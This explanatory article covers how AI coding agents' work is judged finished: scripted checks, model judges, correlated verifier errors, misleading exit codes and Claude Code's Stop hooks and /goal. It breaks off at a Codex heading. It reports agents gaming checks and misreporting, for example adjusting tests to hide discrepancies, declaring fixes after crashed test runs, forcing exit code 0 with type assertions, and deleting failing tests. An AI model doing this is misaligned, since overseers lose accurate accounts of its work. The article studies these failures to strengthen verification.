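# Completion criteria for AI agents: checks run by a program and verdicts given by a model

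## How an agent's work comes to count as finished

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with tools that let it open files, run commands, query a database or send messages. It chooses each step based on the last result. Agents write software, handle customers' requests and compile research, and a single job can take hundreds of steps. Each job needs a completion criterion, the condition that must hold for the work to count as finished. A program can check some criteria, such as whether software builds without errors. Others require a reader's judgment, such as whether an explanation would make sense to a customer. The choice of criterion matters because agents often stop when their work is wrong, and because a badly chosen criterion can also reject good work.

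### The loop and its end

Most agents share one basic design. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools into one text and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a request to use a tool or a message to the user. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool request, and control then returns to the user.

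The form of the model's output therefore determines when the loop ends. If the model outputs a closing message such as "I created the file," the loop ends whether or not the file exists.

A single step from *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides from August 2026, illustrates this. The model requests a run of the project's tests. A test is a small program that runs part of the software on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer; whatever supplies the right answer is called the test's oracle. The harness starts the run, which returns the line "2 failed, 14 passed in 3.1s" with exit code 1. An exit code is the number a program returns when it ends, where zero conventionally means success and any other number means failure. The bare loop allows the model either to fix the two failures next or to write its closing message and leave them.

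At every turn of the loop, an agent must decide what to do next and whether it has already done enough (Liu, *When May an Agent Stop?*, 2026). In the plain design, one model decides both. Afoud and Wu (*VReAct*, 2026) object that nothing outside the loop can then reject its output, and that an agent making no progress cannot decline the task, so it continues until its budget runs out. In their pilot, the versions without any outside check answered none of ten questions and hit a step or token limit every time, while a version with checks answered eight and abstained on two. The pilot had 47 runs on one small model, so these results are only suggestive.

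### Who gives the verdict

The simplest arrangement is to let the working agent decide when it has finished. The UT Austin slides cite a report from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, about an agent that wrote a solution, reread its own code, found nothing wrong and stopped. LangChain kept the model but changed the harness, and the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 52.8 to 66.5. A rule requiring the agent to run a verification before finishing contributed most to the increase.

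Running an agent's work is a better check than reading it, but an agent that writes its own tests is still judging its own work. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to software in stages, compares the agent's own tests with held-out tests, which the agent cannot see while working. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, only 52.7% passed the held-out tests. The figure was 24.5% when the previous stage had failed.

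Alternatively, a program can decide whether the work is finished. In a scripted check, the harness runs a build, a test suite or a database query, and the result determines the verdict without a model's judgment. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which might end by saying that it has booked the flight. That statement is part of the transcript, the record of the agent's messages, commands and command output. But the customer can fly only if there is a reservation in the airline's database, which a query can check.

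The verdict can also come from outside the agent, when a person or another model reads the work and judges it. A model judge is a language model that reads a criterion and some evidence and decides whether the work meets the criterion. An agent judge can also open files and run commands before it decides. For longer work, the judge may have a rubric, a written list of criteria to grade one by one. For software, the evidence is usually the diff, the lines that a change adds and removes. Human reviewers mostly see the diff in a pull request, a change that its author submits for review before it joins the main code. Products differ in which arrangement they use. OpenHands, a coding agent, ordinarily stops when the working model does, but it has a stricter mode in which a second model audits the transcript.

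### Expressiveness and verifiability

Kinds of completion criteria differ in expressiveness, which is the range of requirements they can cover. Verifiability is how far someone who does not trust the checker can reproduce and confirm its verdict.

In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) gives two examples from regulation. A few lines of code can settle whether a firm keeps its logs for twenty-four months, but no amount of code can settle whether a disclosure is adequate. One rule often contains both kinds of requirement. Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check the deadline by comparing two dates, so paying a model to do it wastes money. Deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement, and a program that only looks for the mention of a conflict will pass disclosures that nobody has assessed.

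Criteria that can express more tend to be harder to verify, because more of the interpretation happens during the check itself. Before a program can check a requirement, somebody must reduce it to facts the program can read, such as a date, a status or a number. Anyone can then run the program again and get the same verdict, but the program cannot check whatever the author left out. A model judge takes the requirement in ordinary words, so it can assess tone, clarity or adequacy, but it interprets those words afresh each time. Anyone who doubts the verdict must interpret them too, and may reasonably reach a different one. Anthropic's guide lists the practical consequences. Graders written in code are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they reject valid answers that do not match the expected pattern. Model graders can handle open-ended work, but their verdicts vary between runs and need calibration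 against human experts.

This trade-off has exceptions. An agent judge can recover some verifiability by leaving behind things that others can run. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that breaks a finished job into claims, runs a procedure to check each one and keeps the results, so that an outsider can inspect, replay and dispute the decision. In one case, the official grader had rewarded a program that broke the stated acceptance condition, and the system kept an executable counterexample. However, a model still judges which procedures to run.

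A reproducible verdict can still be wrong. Afoud and Wu write that determinism "buys repeatability, not correctness". If the only faults in a piece of work are ones that a scripted check doesn't test for, the check will pass the work every time.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A checker can accept work that does not meet the requirement, which is a false acceptance, or reject work that does, which is a false rejection. Counting only one kind of error is misleading, because a checker that rejects all work makes no false acceptances but is useless.

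Liu counts both kinds of error, accepting faulty work and rejecting sound work. The experiment used synthetic tasks, such as looking up or totalling figures, and gave each checker 288 snapshots with a deliberate fault and 36 sound ones. When the model checked its own work, it accepted 252 of the faulty snapshots and rejected none of the sound ones. A model judge reading the full transcript accepted only 56 faulty snapshots but also rejected 18 sound ones. Liu's scripted check, which requires recorded evidence for every claim and recomputes each value, made neither error. That perfect score is limited evidence, because the script's author knew about the kinds of fault being tested, and the script's guarantee holds only if the list of requirements behind it is complete.

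*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) traces false acceptances to model judges that treat partial evidence as enough to fully satisfy a criterion. It traces false rejections to judges that add requirements not in the rubric, such as particular wording.

False acceptance is the costlier error where nobody looks at the work again, and its overall frequency has a simple form. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write it as a product:

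Pr(wrong work released) = Pr(wrong) × Pr(accepted given wrong)

Suppose an agent gets 20 of every 100 jobs wrong, and its checker accepts 30% of the wrong ones. Six wrong jobs in every 100 then count as finished (0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06). An agent that got only 10 wrong would reduce this to three. Keeping the original agent but using a stricter checker, which accepts only 10% of wrong jobs, would reduce it to two.

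The conditional rate, meaning the share of bad jobs that a checker accepts, is more useful than its overall accuracy. A checker that accepted everything would be right about 80 of the original 100 jobs but would stop none of the 20 errors. False rejections don't affect the product of the error rate and the conditional rate, but they change what the user receives. If the original checker passes all 80 good jobs, 6 of the 86 jobs released are bad, or 7%. If it rejects half of the good jobs, that rises to 6 of 46, or 13%.

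### Blind spots in common

The formula also shows what happens when the worker and checker fail on the same things. If the checker accepts every mistake the worker makes, the conditional rate is 1 and all 20 bad jobs go out as if there had been no check, even if the checker is excellent at catching errors made by others.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes how this arises without any carelessness or cheating. An agent misreads a requirement, writes code to fit the misreading, and writes tests to fit it as well. Code and tests agree with each other, and both are wrong. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of engineering simulations, this was common: in 71 failed submissions, 28.5% of those examined, the code and the calculation meant to check it shared an unvalidated assumption or error. In another 12.0% the agent met a discrepancy and adjusted the test,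 or its reading of the result, to make the discrepancy go away. (The categories overlap.)

Adding more checks of the same kind helps less than one would expect. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models checks that each accept 30% of errors. If two such checks err independently, 9% of errors pass both, but with a correlation of 0.3 between their verdicts, about 15% do. With five checks, the figures are 0.24% and about 5%. The errors that pass the first check are disproportionately those that checks of that kind tend to miss, so each later check catches a smaller share of what reaches it. If a tenth of the agent's errors pass every such check, two of the 20 bad jobs in the example will be accepted however many checks are added. These figures come from a mathematical model, so they show what effect correlation would have, but not how much correlation there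 is with real agents.

Studies disagree on whether models are more lenient toward their own work. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six small models that answer questions about medical images. When the models checked their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. Every model was also more likely to accept its own errors than those of the other five, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high after adjustment for each checker's general leniency. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) examined code repairs made after a change to an outside programming interface. Tests written by the same model that wrote the repair accepted 16.1% of wrong repairs on average, compared with 18.7% for tests written by a different model. In that study, the test writer's skill seems to have mattered more than its independence.

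People can't know whether switching to a different model as judge will help unless someone measures how much the two models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors coincide more among accurate models and among models from one developer, which are the models people would choose. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculate that ten model judges gave about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. But in the rubric study, the mistakes of three leading judges overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), the reviewing models could revise the drafts they read. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 26 failing drafts by GPT-5.5 and broke 5 working ones. GPT-5.5 repaired 3 of Claude's failing drafts and broke 13 working ones. When Claude reviewed its own drafts, it repaired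 3 and broke 3.

Giving a judge different evidence seems safer than using a different model as the judge. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that in 72% of them, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. A model annotated the runs and no human checked a subset, so the exact percentages may be off. The researchers recommend tests wherever an oracle exists, for the requirements those tests cover, and elsewhere judges that read what the worker ignored.

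### Judgement before the work or after it

A scripted check also involves judgement, which its author exercises when writing it. Rhodes borrows a distinction from law between rules, whose content is settled before anyone acts, and standards, whose content is settled when someone judges the conduct. For example, "disclose promptly" is a standard, while "disclose within three business days" is a rule whose author had to decide what "promptly" means before seeing any disclosures.

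Deciding early what counts as finished helps engineers resolve disagreements. Two engineers can read the same specification and differ over an unusual case, and Anthropic's guide recommends writing the checks partly because doing so forces them to settle it. The UT Austin slides advise naming the evidence that will decide acceptance "before you have a diff to like". But criteria chosen early can also be bad. In an airline-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 failed the check as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution did.

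Anyone who gives work to an agent has to decide which requirements a program can check, which need judgement, and whether that judgement should come before or after the work. Relying on a model to sort the requirements is risky. Rhodes asked four models to label requirements as checkable by a fixed procedure or not, and they agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, but their agreement collapsed on regulatory text. When their labels for a deployed agent's operating rules were compared with reference labels, which also came from a model, all four tended to label requirements as checkable when they needed judgement.

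## Which requirements of a refund feature an exit code can settle

In a constructed example, an online shop asks an agent to add a refund endpoint, an address to which the shop's other software sends a request when a customer wants money back. Each request specifies an order and an amount, and the endpoint either refunds the customer or rejects the request. The shop sets eight requirements. The software must build, pass type checking, and produce no warnings from its linter, a program that searches code for known bad patterns. The endpoint must reject refunds above $500 unless a manager has approved them, and a repeated request must not cause a second refund. The agent must not change unrelated files. The error text must be clear to support staff, and the change must be safe to release.

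Someone could write a script that ends with exit code 0 for each of the eight requirements, but the scripts would differ greatly in how well that result shows the requirement is met.

| Requirement | Check | What exit code 0 establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| It builds | The build command | The tools could translate and package the code | Whether the code does the right thing, and often whether its types match |
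| Types check | The type checker, as a separate command | The checker found no operation on a value of the wrong declared type | Wrong amounts, and values whose types the programmer overrode |
| The linter is clean | The linter, with the shop's list of rules | No listed pattern occurs in the files it scanned | Every fault without a pattern on the list |
| Refunds above $500 need approval | Tests that send requests with and without approval | The endpoint gave the expected answers to those requests | Other requests, and whether $500 is a sensible limit |
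| A repeated request does not refund twice | A test that sends one request twice and counts the payments | That run produced one payment | Simultaneous requests, and a crash between the two |
| No unrelated file changes | A script that compares the changed files with a permitted list | Every changed file is on the list | Whether the list is right, and stray edits inside permitted files |
| The error text is clear | A script that looks for an order number and a reason | The text contains both | Whether support staff understand it |
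| The change is safe to release | All of the checks above | Each of them passed | What could go wrong outside them, and how much risk the shop will bear |

### Build, types and lint

Because the build, the type check and the linter are not specific to refunds, any project can run them from the first day, but they establish little about the refund feature.

A build may succeed even when the code puts text where a number belongs. Much web software is written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript in which programmers declare what type of value each variable holds, such as a number or a piece of text. Browsers can't run these declarations, so the build tool strips them out and packages the rest. According to the documentation of Vue, a framework for web interfaces, builds based on the tool Vite do this without checking any types. *The compiler and runtime*, a guide to TypeScript, has a one-line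 example that declares a variable as a number and assigns it the text "three thousand", and the build succeeds. In refund code, such a mistake could turn a $60 refund with $5 of postage into $605, because JavaScript joins the text "60" and the number 5 into "605".

A type checker catches that mistake. OpenDSA's *Types in Programming Languages*, a textbook chapter, quotes the computer scientist Benjamin Pierce's definition of a type system as "a tractable syntactic method for proving the absence of certain program behaviors". "Syntactic" means that the checker works from the program's text without running it, so its result covers every possible run, whereas a test covers one. However, it can rule out only certain behaviors. A checker can establish that both numbers in a division are integers, but ordinary type systems can't establish that the second is never zero. For the refund endpoint,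 the checker can confirm that the amount is a number, but it usually can't determine whether the amount is in dollars or cents.

TypeScript's guarantee is weaker still. *Soundness*, a page of the official TypeScript documentation, lists cases in which the checker lets errors through. A programmer can assert that the text "23" is a number, and the checker accepts the assertion without testing it when the program runs. An agent that needs exit code 0 can get it by adding such an assertion.

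The result also covers only the files that the command names. In the UT Austin slides, Codex runs six commands in response to one prompt. It runs the linter and the type checker on a single file each, and its first test command runs only tests matching the word "empty". It runs the full test suite last. If it had stopped before that, every exit code could have been 0 with most of the project unchecked.

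### The approval limit and the repeated request

The requirement "Refuse refunds above $500 without approval" leaves a good deal undecided. Do two $300 refunds on one order count as $600? May a manager approve a refund to herself? How does the limit apply to an order in euros? Once the shop has answered these questions, the test for a simple dollar refund is short. A request for $500.00 without approval should result in a payment. A request for $500.01 without approval should result in a refusal, with no payment in the database. The same $500.01 request with approval should result in a payment. The amounts need to be this close to the limit because tests at $400 and $600 would also pass on code that set the limit at $550.

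Exit code 0 then shows that the endpoint enforced the limit in those three cases. It doesn't show whether $500 is a sensible limit, which depends on what fraud costs the shop and how long customers will wait for a manager. A script could help by counting how many of last year's refunds exceeded $500, but someone would still have to decide how many is too many.

A model can do some of the work of translating rules into tests. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eistv (2026) had models write oracles from plain-language business requirements, without access to the code or to example answers. The oracles agreed more closely with the requirements than with the software's behavior, which is desirable when the software has a bug. They found no clear relation between a requirement's ambiguity and its oracle's accuracy, though their confidence intervals were wide. A shop therefore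 can't assume that a clearly written rule will produce a correct test.

Refusals are easy to leave out of a test suite. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), which tests agents on very long software jobs, describes a run in which an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 submitted its work after its own test loop reported 34,212 passes and no failures. The stricter official verifier included negative cases (inputs the software should reject), which the agent's loop had silently accepted. A refund suite that tests only ordinary refunds under $500 has the same gap, because an endpoint that ignores approval altogether would pass every test.

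The rule about repeated requests exists because the network can lose the endpoint's reply after a refund is paid, and the customer's app then tries again. The usual remedy is for the app to attach the same identifier to both attempts, so that the endpoint can recognise the second. An obvious test sends one request twice and counts the payments. But if the test refunds the whole of an $80 order, the second attempt fails because there is nothing left to refund, and the test passes even if the endpoint ignores the identifier. With a $20 refund on the same order, that endpoint would pay twice.

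This kind of accident happens in real projects. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, followed an agent's repair to Django, a widely used web framework. Programs often hold output back and send it in batches, and a "flush" command sends whatever is waiting immediately. A Django component that wraps the output was not passing the flush command on. The official test writes some text, flushes, writes again, and then checks whether a flush ever reached the underlying output. The agent, running a Qwen model, made every write trigger a flush but left the flush command broken. The test failed on the original code and passed on the repaired code, as it should for a correct repair. But when Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes after a write and then called flush directly, nothing happened. The repair also caused an error with outputs that could be written to but had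 no flush command, which Django had previously supported. A second model, Devstral, repaired the same fault properly and got the same result on the official test.

Tests can also cover every part of a feature but miss the connection between the parts. *828 Tests Passed. The Feature Didn't Work*, by the makers of SAM, a platform for running coding agents, describes eight pull requests that went through linting, type checking, 828 passing tests and an automated reviewer. Submitting a task for an agent to work on, which was the point of the platform, did not work at all. The shop's refund feature could fail in the same way if the approval rule and the payment module were each well tested but no code called one from the other. At least one test has to send a request to the running endpoint and check that the money reached a test account.

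When an agent writes its own tests, a pass may be very weak evidence that the work is correct. *FeatureArc* compares attempts at the same stage of the same task. Attempts that ended with the agent's own tests passing passed the held-out tests 52.9% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for attempts that ended with any of the agent's tests failing.

### Files, wording and release

A script can do most of the check for unrelated changes by listing the changed files and comparing them with a list that the shop permits. The script must do the comparison itself because git diff, the standard command for showing changes, normally returns 0 whether or not it finds any, and it omits new files that the agent has not yet registered with git. Deciding which files to permit takes judgement. If the refund code needs a correction to a rounding function that the whole shop shares, a strict list makes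 the script reject a necessary change, while a loose list lets the agent rewrite the checkout page. With either list, the script cannot detect an unrelated edit inside the refund file.

A script can check much less about the error text. It can require every refusal to include the order number and the word "approval", but both "Order 1187: approval state invalid (E4012)" and "Order 1187 needs a manager's approval because the refund is over $500" would pass. A support worker would know what to do next only from the second. A rule against internal codes could exclude the first message, but each added rule would exclude only the kind of unclear message its author had thought of. The shop would learn more by showing the text to a few support workers, or to a model judge if people are not available.

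A reviewer has to judge whether the change is safe to release by weighing what else could break and how easily the shop could undo the damage. The shop could define "safe" as "all the other checks pass" and settle the requirement with an exit code, but the requirement would then be redundant.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

The shop's tests leave most requests untried, and no general tool can read the code of every possible endpoint and always report correctly whether it could pay more than $500 without approval. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem concerns what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks. A property of a program's behavior is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. For any non-trivial property, no program can correctly determine whether each possible program has it.

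The refund rule shows why. For any program P that makes no payments, we could write a new program that runs P and then pays out $501 without approval. The new program would break the rule if and only if P finishes, so if the tool existed, we could use it to find out whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P, so the tool can't exist.

The theorem rules out a checker that is right about all programs, but the shop only needs to check one endpoint. Given an exact statement of the rule and enough money, a programmer could write the endpoint simply enough for a proof that it never breaks the rule. The theorem does explain why every general-purpose checker must sometimes give a wrong verdict or none, and the checker's designers choose which.

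Designers of type checkers usually choose to reject too many programs rather than too few. OpenDSA gives the example of a program that returns 5 if some complicated test is true and otherwise commits a type error. If the test is always true, the error never occurs, but the checker can't establish that in general, so it may reject the program anyway. A false rejection usually takes little effort to fix, because the agent can rewrite the code in a form that the checker accepts.

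Tests err in the other direction. They can pass a faulty endpoint, because they try only a sample of the possible inputs. If the endpoint takes any amount up to $1,000 in whole cents, there are 100,000 amounts, and 200,000 requests if each amount is tried with and without approval. A computer could try all of these, but it could not also try every order history, every currency and every sequence in which two requests might arrive. Property tests, which generate inputs automatically, make the sample larger, but they still miss any faults that lie outside it.

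### Where the right answers come from

Even a test of every request would need the right response to each specified. That is easy for the $500 rule but not for other parts of a refund. Suppose a customer buys items at $60 and $40 with a voucher that takes $15 off orders over $80, pays $85, and returns the $40 item. The shop could refund the list price, $40. It could spread the discount over both items and refund $34. Or it could decide that the remaining $60 order no longer qualifies for the voucher, and refund $25. Once somebody has chosen one of these answers, a program can check it to the cent.

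Software testers call the difficulty of finding right answers the oracle problem. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if working out the right answer is too difficult in practice. Her examples included programs that people write precisely because they don't know the answer. The standard survey is by Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. They write D for an oracle's verdict on something a program did, and G for the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that is always right:

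Sound: D accepts ⇒ G accepts

Complete: G accepts ⇒ D accepts

An unsound oracle accepts wrong behaviour, and an incomplete one rejects correct behaviour. Both terms apply only to observed behaviour, so a suite could have a perfect oracle for every request it sends and still accept a faulty endpoint because it never sent the request that would have exposed the fault. Choosing the requests is a separate problem from judging the responses, and an exit code of 0 depends on both.

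Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on test oracles from 1978 to 2012. The largest group, 317, dealt with oracles drawn from formal specifications, which most testers in industry do not have. Some oracles need no specification, such as a check for crashes, which are faults in almost any program. For less obvious failures, a person usually has to supply the answer, which takes up their time.

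Language models can easily write down an expected result without having a reason to believe it. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies and sorts their oracles by what a tester could cite to defend a verdict: a written specification, the current code, an earlier version, a separate implementation, a person's criteria, the model's own knowledge, or an evident failure such as a crash. Just over half of the studies used no specification. Two tests with identical code can differ in this respect. A test that expects $34 for a returned item because the shop's policy spreads discounts can expose a fault in the code, while one that expects $34 because the agent ran the new code and copied the result can only detect later changes. If the policy actually calls for $25, the second test will pass while the code is wrong and fail once it is corrected.

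*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that people typically judge test generators by whether the tests pass and whether they run the changed code. When the code is faulty, a test that expects the same wrong answer meets both criteria and gets a perfect score.

Another way around the oracle problem is to write a test that doesn't check for a specific result. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 86,156 sets of changes to test files by five coding agents. In 80.2% of them, the added lines contained no assertion (a line that states what must be true of the result) or only a weak one, such as a check that the program returned something. A refund test like this passes even if the endpoint pays $605 instead of $65. The 80.2% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because a changed file may already have had good assertions.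 Among newly created files, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The data end in July 2025, and today's agents may do better. However, the study counted an assertion as strong if it compared the result with a value, even if that value was wrong.

### Exit codes that mislead

Unlike in the cases so far, an exit code can differ from what the check found, and the systems that act on it have no other information. GitHub, where many projects keep their code, runs automated checks on proposed changes and uses the exit code to set the status it displays, according to its *Setting exit codes for actions*.

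The shop's agent might put its refund tests in a folder that the test program does not search. A run that finds no tests has no failures, but pytest, the most common test program for Python, does not count it as a pass. Its documentation page *Exit codes* lists a separate code for such a run, 5, so a rule that accepts only 0 would reject it. The same page refers users who dislike this behaviour to an add-on that changes it. A run that finds one old test and misses twenty new ones has no such safeguard, and returns 0 if the old test passes. A harness can guard against this by requiring the refund tests by name or by checking how many tests ran.

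A failing exit code can also be lost when a vertical bar on the command line sends one program's output into another. An agent that wants only the end of a long test report can send the report to a program called tail, which prints the last lines. According to GNU's *Pipelines*, the manual page for the widely used Bash shell, the exit code of the combination is that of the last program, unless the user turns on an option called pipefail. So if the tests fail and tail successfully prints the end of their report, the exit code is 0. In *Using Claude Code, May 2026*, okuvshynov (2026) complains that Claude Code runs long commands in this form, which hides their progress. It would also hide a failing exit code.

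Automated checking services have the same weakness. Atlassian's *Pipelines builds succeeds even on command failure* documents it for Bitbucket. On GitHub, according to Open edX's *GitHub Actions Best Practices*, the protective option is on only if the project names Bash as its shell, even though Bash is the default. Sometimes a person has suppressed failures by adding "|| true" to a command, which makes it return 0 whatever happens. This is useful for a step that doesn't matter, but *fix(ci): remove || true from test workflows, add timeouts and log uploads* (kovtcharov-amd, 2026) removed it from five sets of automated checks in which broken tests had never failed the build.

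A non-zero code can mislead too. In one repair that Gao studied, to pytest itself, the agent accidentally deleted a line that pytest needs to start, so every check crashed before reaching the code it was meant to test. Gao records such a result as "unknown" because the requested behaviour was never tried. When Gao put the line back, the test ran and failed because the original fault was still there. In a similar case in Django, the agent declared the problem fixed although both of its test runs had crashed. A harness that records only pass or fail would have rejected this work, but it would have sent the agent looking for a fault in the wrong place.

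Flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others with no change to the code, are harder to deal with. Suppose the refund endpoint looks up a request's identifier, pays, and only then records the identifier. Two copies of a request that arrive together can both get past the lookup, so the customer receives two refunds. A test that sends both copies at once might catch this in one run out of ten, so a single run accepts the faulty code 90% of the time. Many teams rerun a failed test and accept any pass. If they allow up to three runs, they reject the faulty code only when all three fail, so the chance of accepting it rises to 99.9% (1 − 0.1³).

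Rerunning tests can be reasonable because correct code sometimes fails them. If a suite has 200 tests and each fails at random once in a thousand runs, correct code fails the suite 18% of the time (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). An agent might then try to fix code that already works. The exit code is the same whether the cause is a double refund or a slow test machine, so someone has to find out why the test failed before deciding to rerun it.

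## Who rules that the agent may stop in Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands

An exit code keeps an agent working only if the harness acts on it when the agent tries to stop. Suppose a project has 14 tests of its login code in a folder called test/auth, two of them fail, and a developer wants the agent to continue until "all tests in test/auth pass". A test program can check this condition by itself. In Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands, however, the program's exit code determines whether the agent may stop only if the developer sets up a script for this. All three also have a built-in goal feature, in which a model decides.

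Each mechanism acts at the end of a turn, which is one complete run of the agent's loop and may include dozens of tool calls.

### Stop hooks in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Users can attach hooks, which are actions the harness runs automatically at fixed points in a session. A Stop hook runs whenever Claude finishes responding. It can run a command, ask a model whether a condition is met, or start a separate agent to investigate. Each option has a different default time limit.

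| Stop hook | What gives the verdict | What it can examine | Default time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | A script, normally through its exit code | Anything a program can run or read | 10 minutes |
| Prompt | One call to a model | The text that Claude Code sends it | 30 seconds |
| Agent | A model with tools, for up to 50 turns | Files and the results of commands | 60 seconds |

With a command hook, Claude Code starts the script when Claude tries to stop, and the script runs the tests. Exit code 0 lets Claude stop. Exit code 2 keeps Claude working and gives it the script's error output as the reason, such as the names of the two failing tests. Claude Code treats nearly every other code as a fault in the hook and lets Claude stop.

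A hook that contained only "npm test", the standard test command in JavaScript projects, would therefore let Claude stop with two tests failing, because test programs usually return 1 when a test fails. Pytest returns 5 when it finds no tests, which would also let Claude stop. Anthropic warns users about this and tells them to return 2 from any hook that enforces a rule, so the script has to convert every failure code to 2.

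Even if the script returns 2, Claude Code treats the hook as broken and lets Claude stop when the script prints nothing to standard output and its error output mentions a missing file. A login test that fails because its sample data is missing could produce such an error. The script can avoid this by returning 0 and printing a structured message with the decision "block" and a reason.

If a Stop hook's script runs out of time, it gives no decision, so Claude stops. A test suite that takes eleven minutes would therefore never keep Claude working unless the developer raised the time limit. Users can set many other hooks to block the action when the hook fails, but that setting has no effect on Stop hooks, because sending Claude back to work would not repair a broken script.

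Claude Code also limits how many times in a row a hook can keep the agent from stopping. After eight consecutive continuations, it overrides the next block and ends the turn. The count resets each time Claude calls a tool, so the limit applies only to an agent that keeps replying with text alone. An agent that keeps editing the login code and failing the tests can continue well past eight.

Another safeguard, a flag passed to every Stop hook, can weaken the check. The flag is true when Claude is already working because of an earlier block, and Anthropic's guide advises that scripts exit early in that case. A test script that follows this advice blocks only once. If Claude then makes one unsuccessful repair and stops again, the script lets it stop without running the tests. If the agent can plausibly meet the condition, ignoring the flag and relying on the cap makes the check stricter, though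 the run may take longer and cost more.

Stop hooks also run when Claude stops for a reason other than finishing the task. If Claude stops to ask which login providers the project should support while tests are still failing, a hook script that requires passing tests sends it back to work without an answer.

With a prompt hook, the developer writes a condition instead of a script, such as "All tests in test/auth pass". Claude Code sends the condition to a model together with data about the event, including Claude's last message. The model answers yes or no with a reason, and a no goes back to Claude as its next instruction. The model can also mark the condition as impossible, in which case Claude may stop. If Claude's last message was "I fixed the token check and all 14 tests pass", the model can't run the tests to check.

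An agent hook is better suited because it starts an agent judge that can inspect the project. But its default limit is 60 seconds, so a test suite that takes three minutes would exceed it, though the suite would fit easily within a command hook's default limit. Anthropic marks agent hooks as experimental and recommends command hooks for production. For the login tests, a script could pass on the result directly, whereas an agent judge adds cost and might misread it. An agent judge would be more useful for a condition that requires reading the tests, such as "every test in test/auth covers a refused login as well as a successful one".

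### A transcript judge behind /goal

A developer sets up a hook by editing a settings file, and the hook then applies to every session that the file covers. For a single job, the developer can instead type "/goal all tests in test/auth pass". Anthropic describes /goal as a wrapper around a prompt-based Stop hook that lasts for one session. The condition also serves as Claude's first instruction, so the developer doesn't need to write a separate request.

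After each turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, which returns one of three verdicts with a short reason. "Not yet met" starts another turn, with the reason as guidance. "Met" clears the goal and records it as achieved. "Impossible" also clears the goal but records it as failed. VentureBeat's May 2026 report on the feature described only two outcomes, done or not done.

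A session with the login tests might go as follows. In the first turn, Claude changes how the code reads login tokens and writes that the tests should now pass. The evaluator finds no test run in the conversation and returns "not yet met". In the second turn, Claude runs the tests, gets 13 passes and one failure, and stops to describe the failure. The evaluator again returns "not yet met". In the third turn, Claude fixes the remaining fault, reruns the tests and gets "14 passed". The evaluator returns "met", and control goes back to the developer.

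The evaluator ran no tests during this session because it can't run commands or open files. It rules only on what the conversation contains. Anthropic therefore advises users to write conditions that Claude's own output can demonstrate, and to name the proof, such as "npm test exits 0". This wording specifies the evidence that Claude should produce and the evaluator should look for. Under /goal, a model judges whether the condition is met, and no program compares the exit code with zero to decide whether Claude may stop.

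The evaluator can therefore reach a wrong verdict from a genuine test report. Claude might get 14 passes and then tidy the login code, which makes the report out of date. It might run one file from test/auth instead of the whole folder, or hide a failing exit code by piping the output through tail. The commands and edits are in the conversation, so a careful evaluator could detect any of these problems. A command hook would avoid them by running the whole folder again on the current code.

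Both the script and the /goal evaluator could miss a deleted test. If Claude removed the two failing tests, the remaining 12 would all pass. To catch this, a script would have to count the tests as well as run them. Under /goal, the developer could add a constraint that no test file may change, as Anthropic suggests, but the evaluator would then have to notice the deletion.

A developer can limit the length of a run by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition, but the evaluator still decides whether the run has reached that limit. It judges from the conversation, where Claude reports how many turns it has taken. The harness enforces a few limits itself. If Claude answers the evaluator for several turns without using a tool, Claude Code stops the loop and leaves the goal set. It clears the goal if a turn fails on an error that the user must fix, such as an exhausted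 credit balance.

If Claude starts the tests in the background and ends its turn, Claude Code skips the evaluation until a turn ends with no background work running, so the evaluator doesn't rule on unfinished tests. After 30 minutes of waiting, Claude Code prompts Claude to check the running tasks and fix or stop any that are stuck.

VentureBeat quotes Sean Brownell, a solutions director at the software company Sprinklr, who supports separating the worker from the judge because "you can't trust a model to judge its own homework". He thinks the loop works best for jobs with an end state that someone can verify, such as repairing a test suite, and would leave design decisions to a person. VentureBeat adds that developers could already build something similar with LangGraph or Google's Agent Development Kit, but had to write the judge and the stopping logic themselves.

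### The working model's own verdict in Codex

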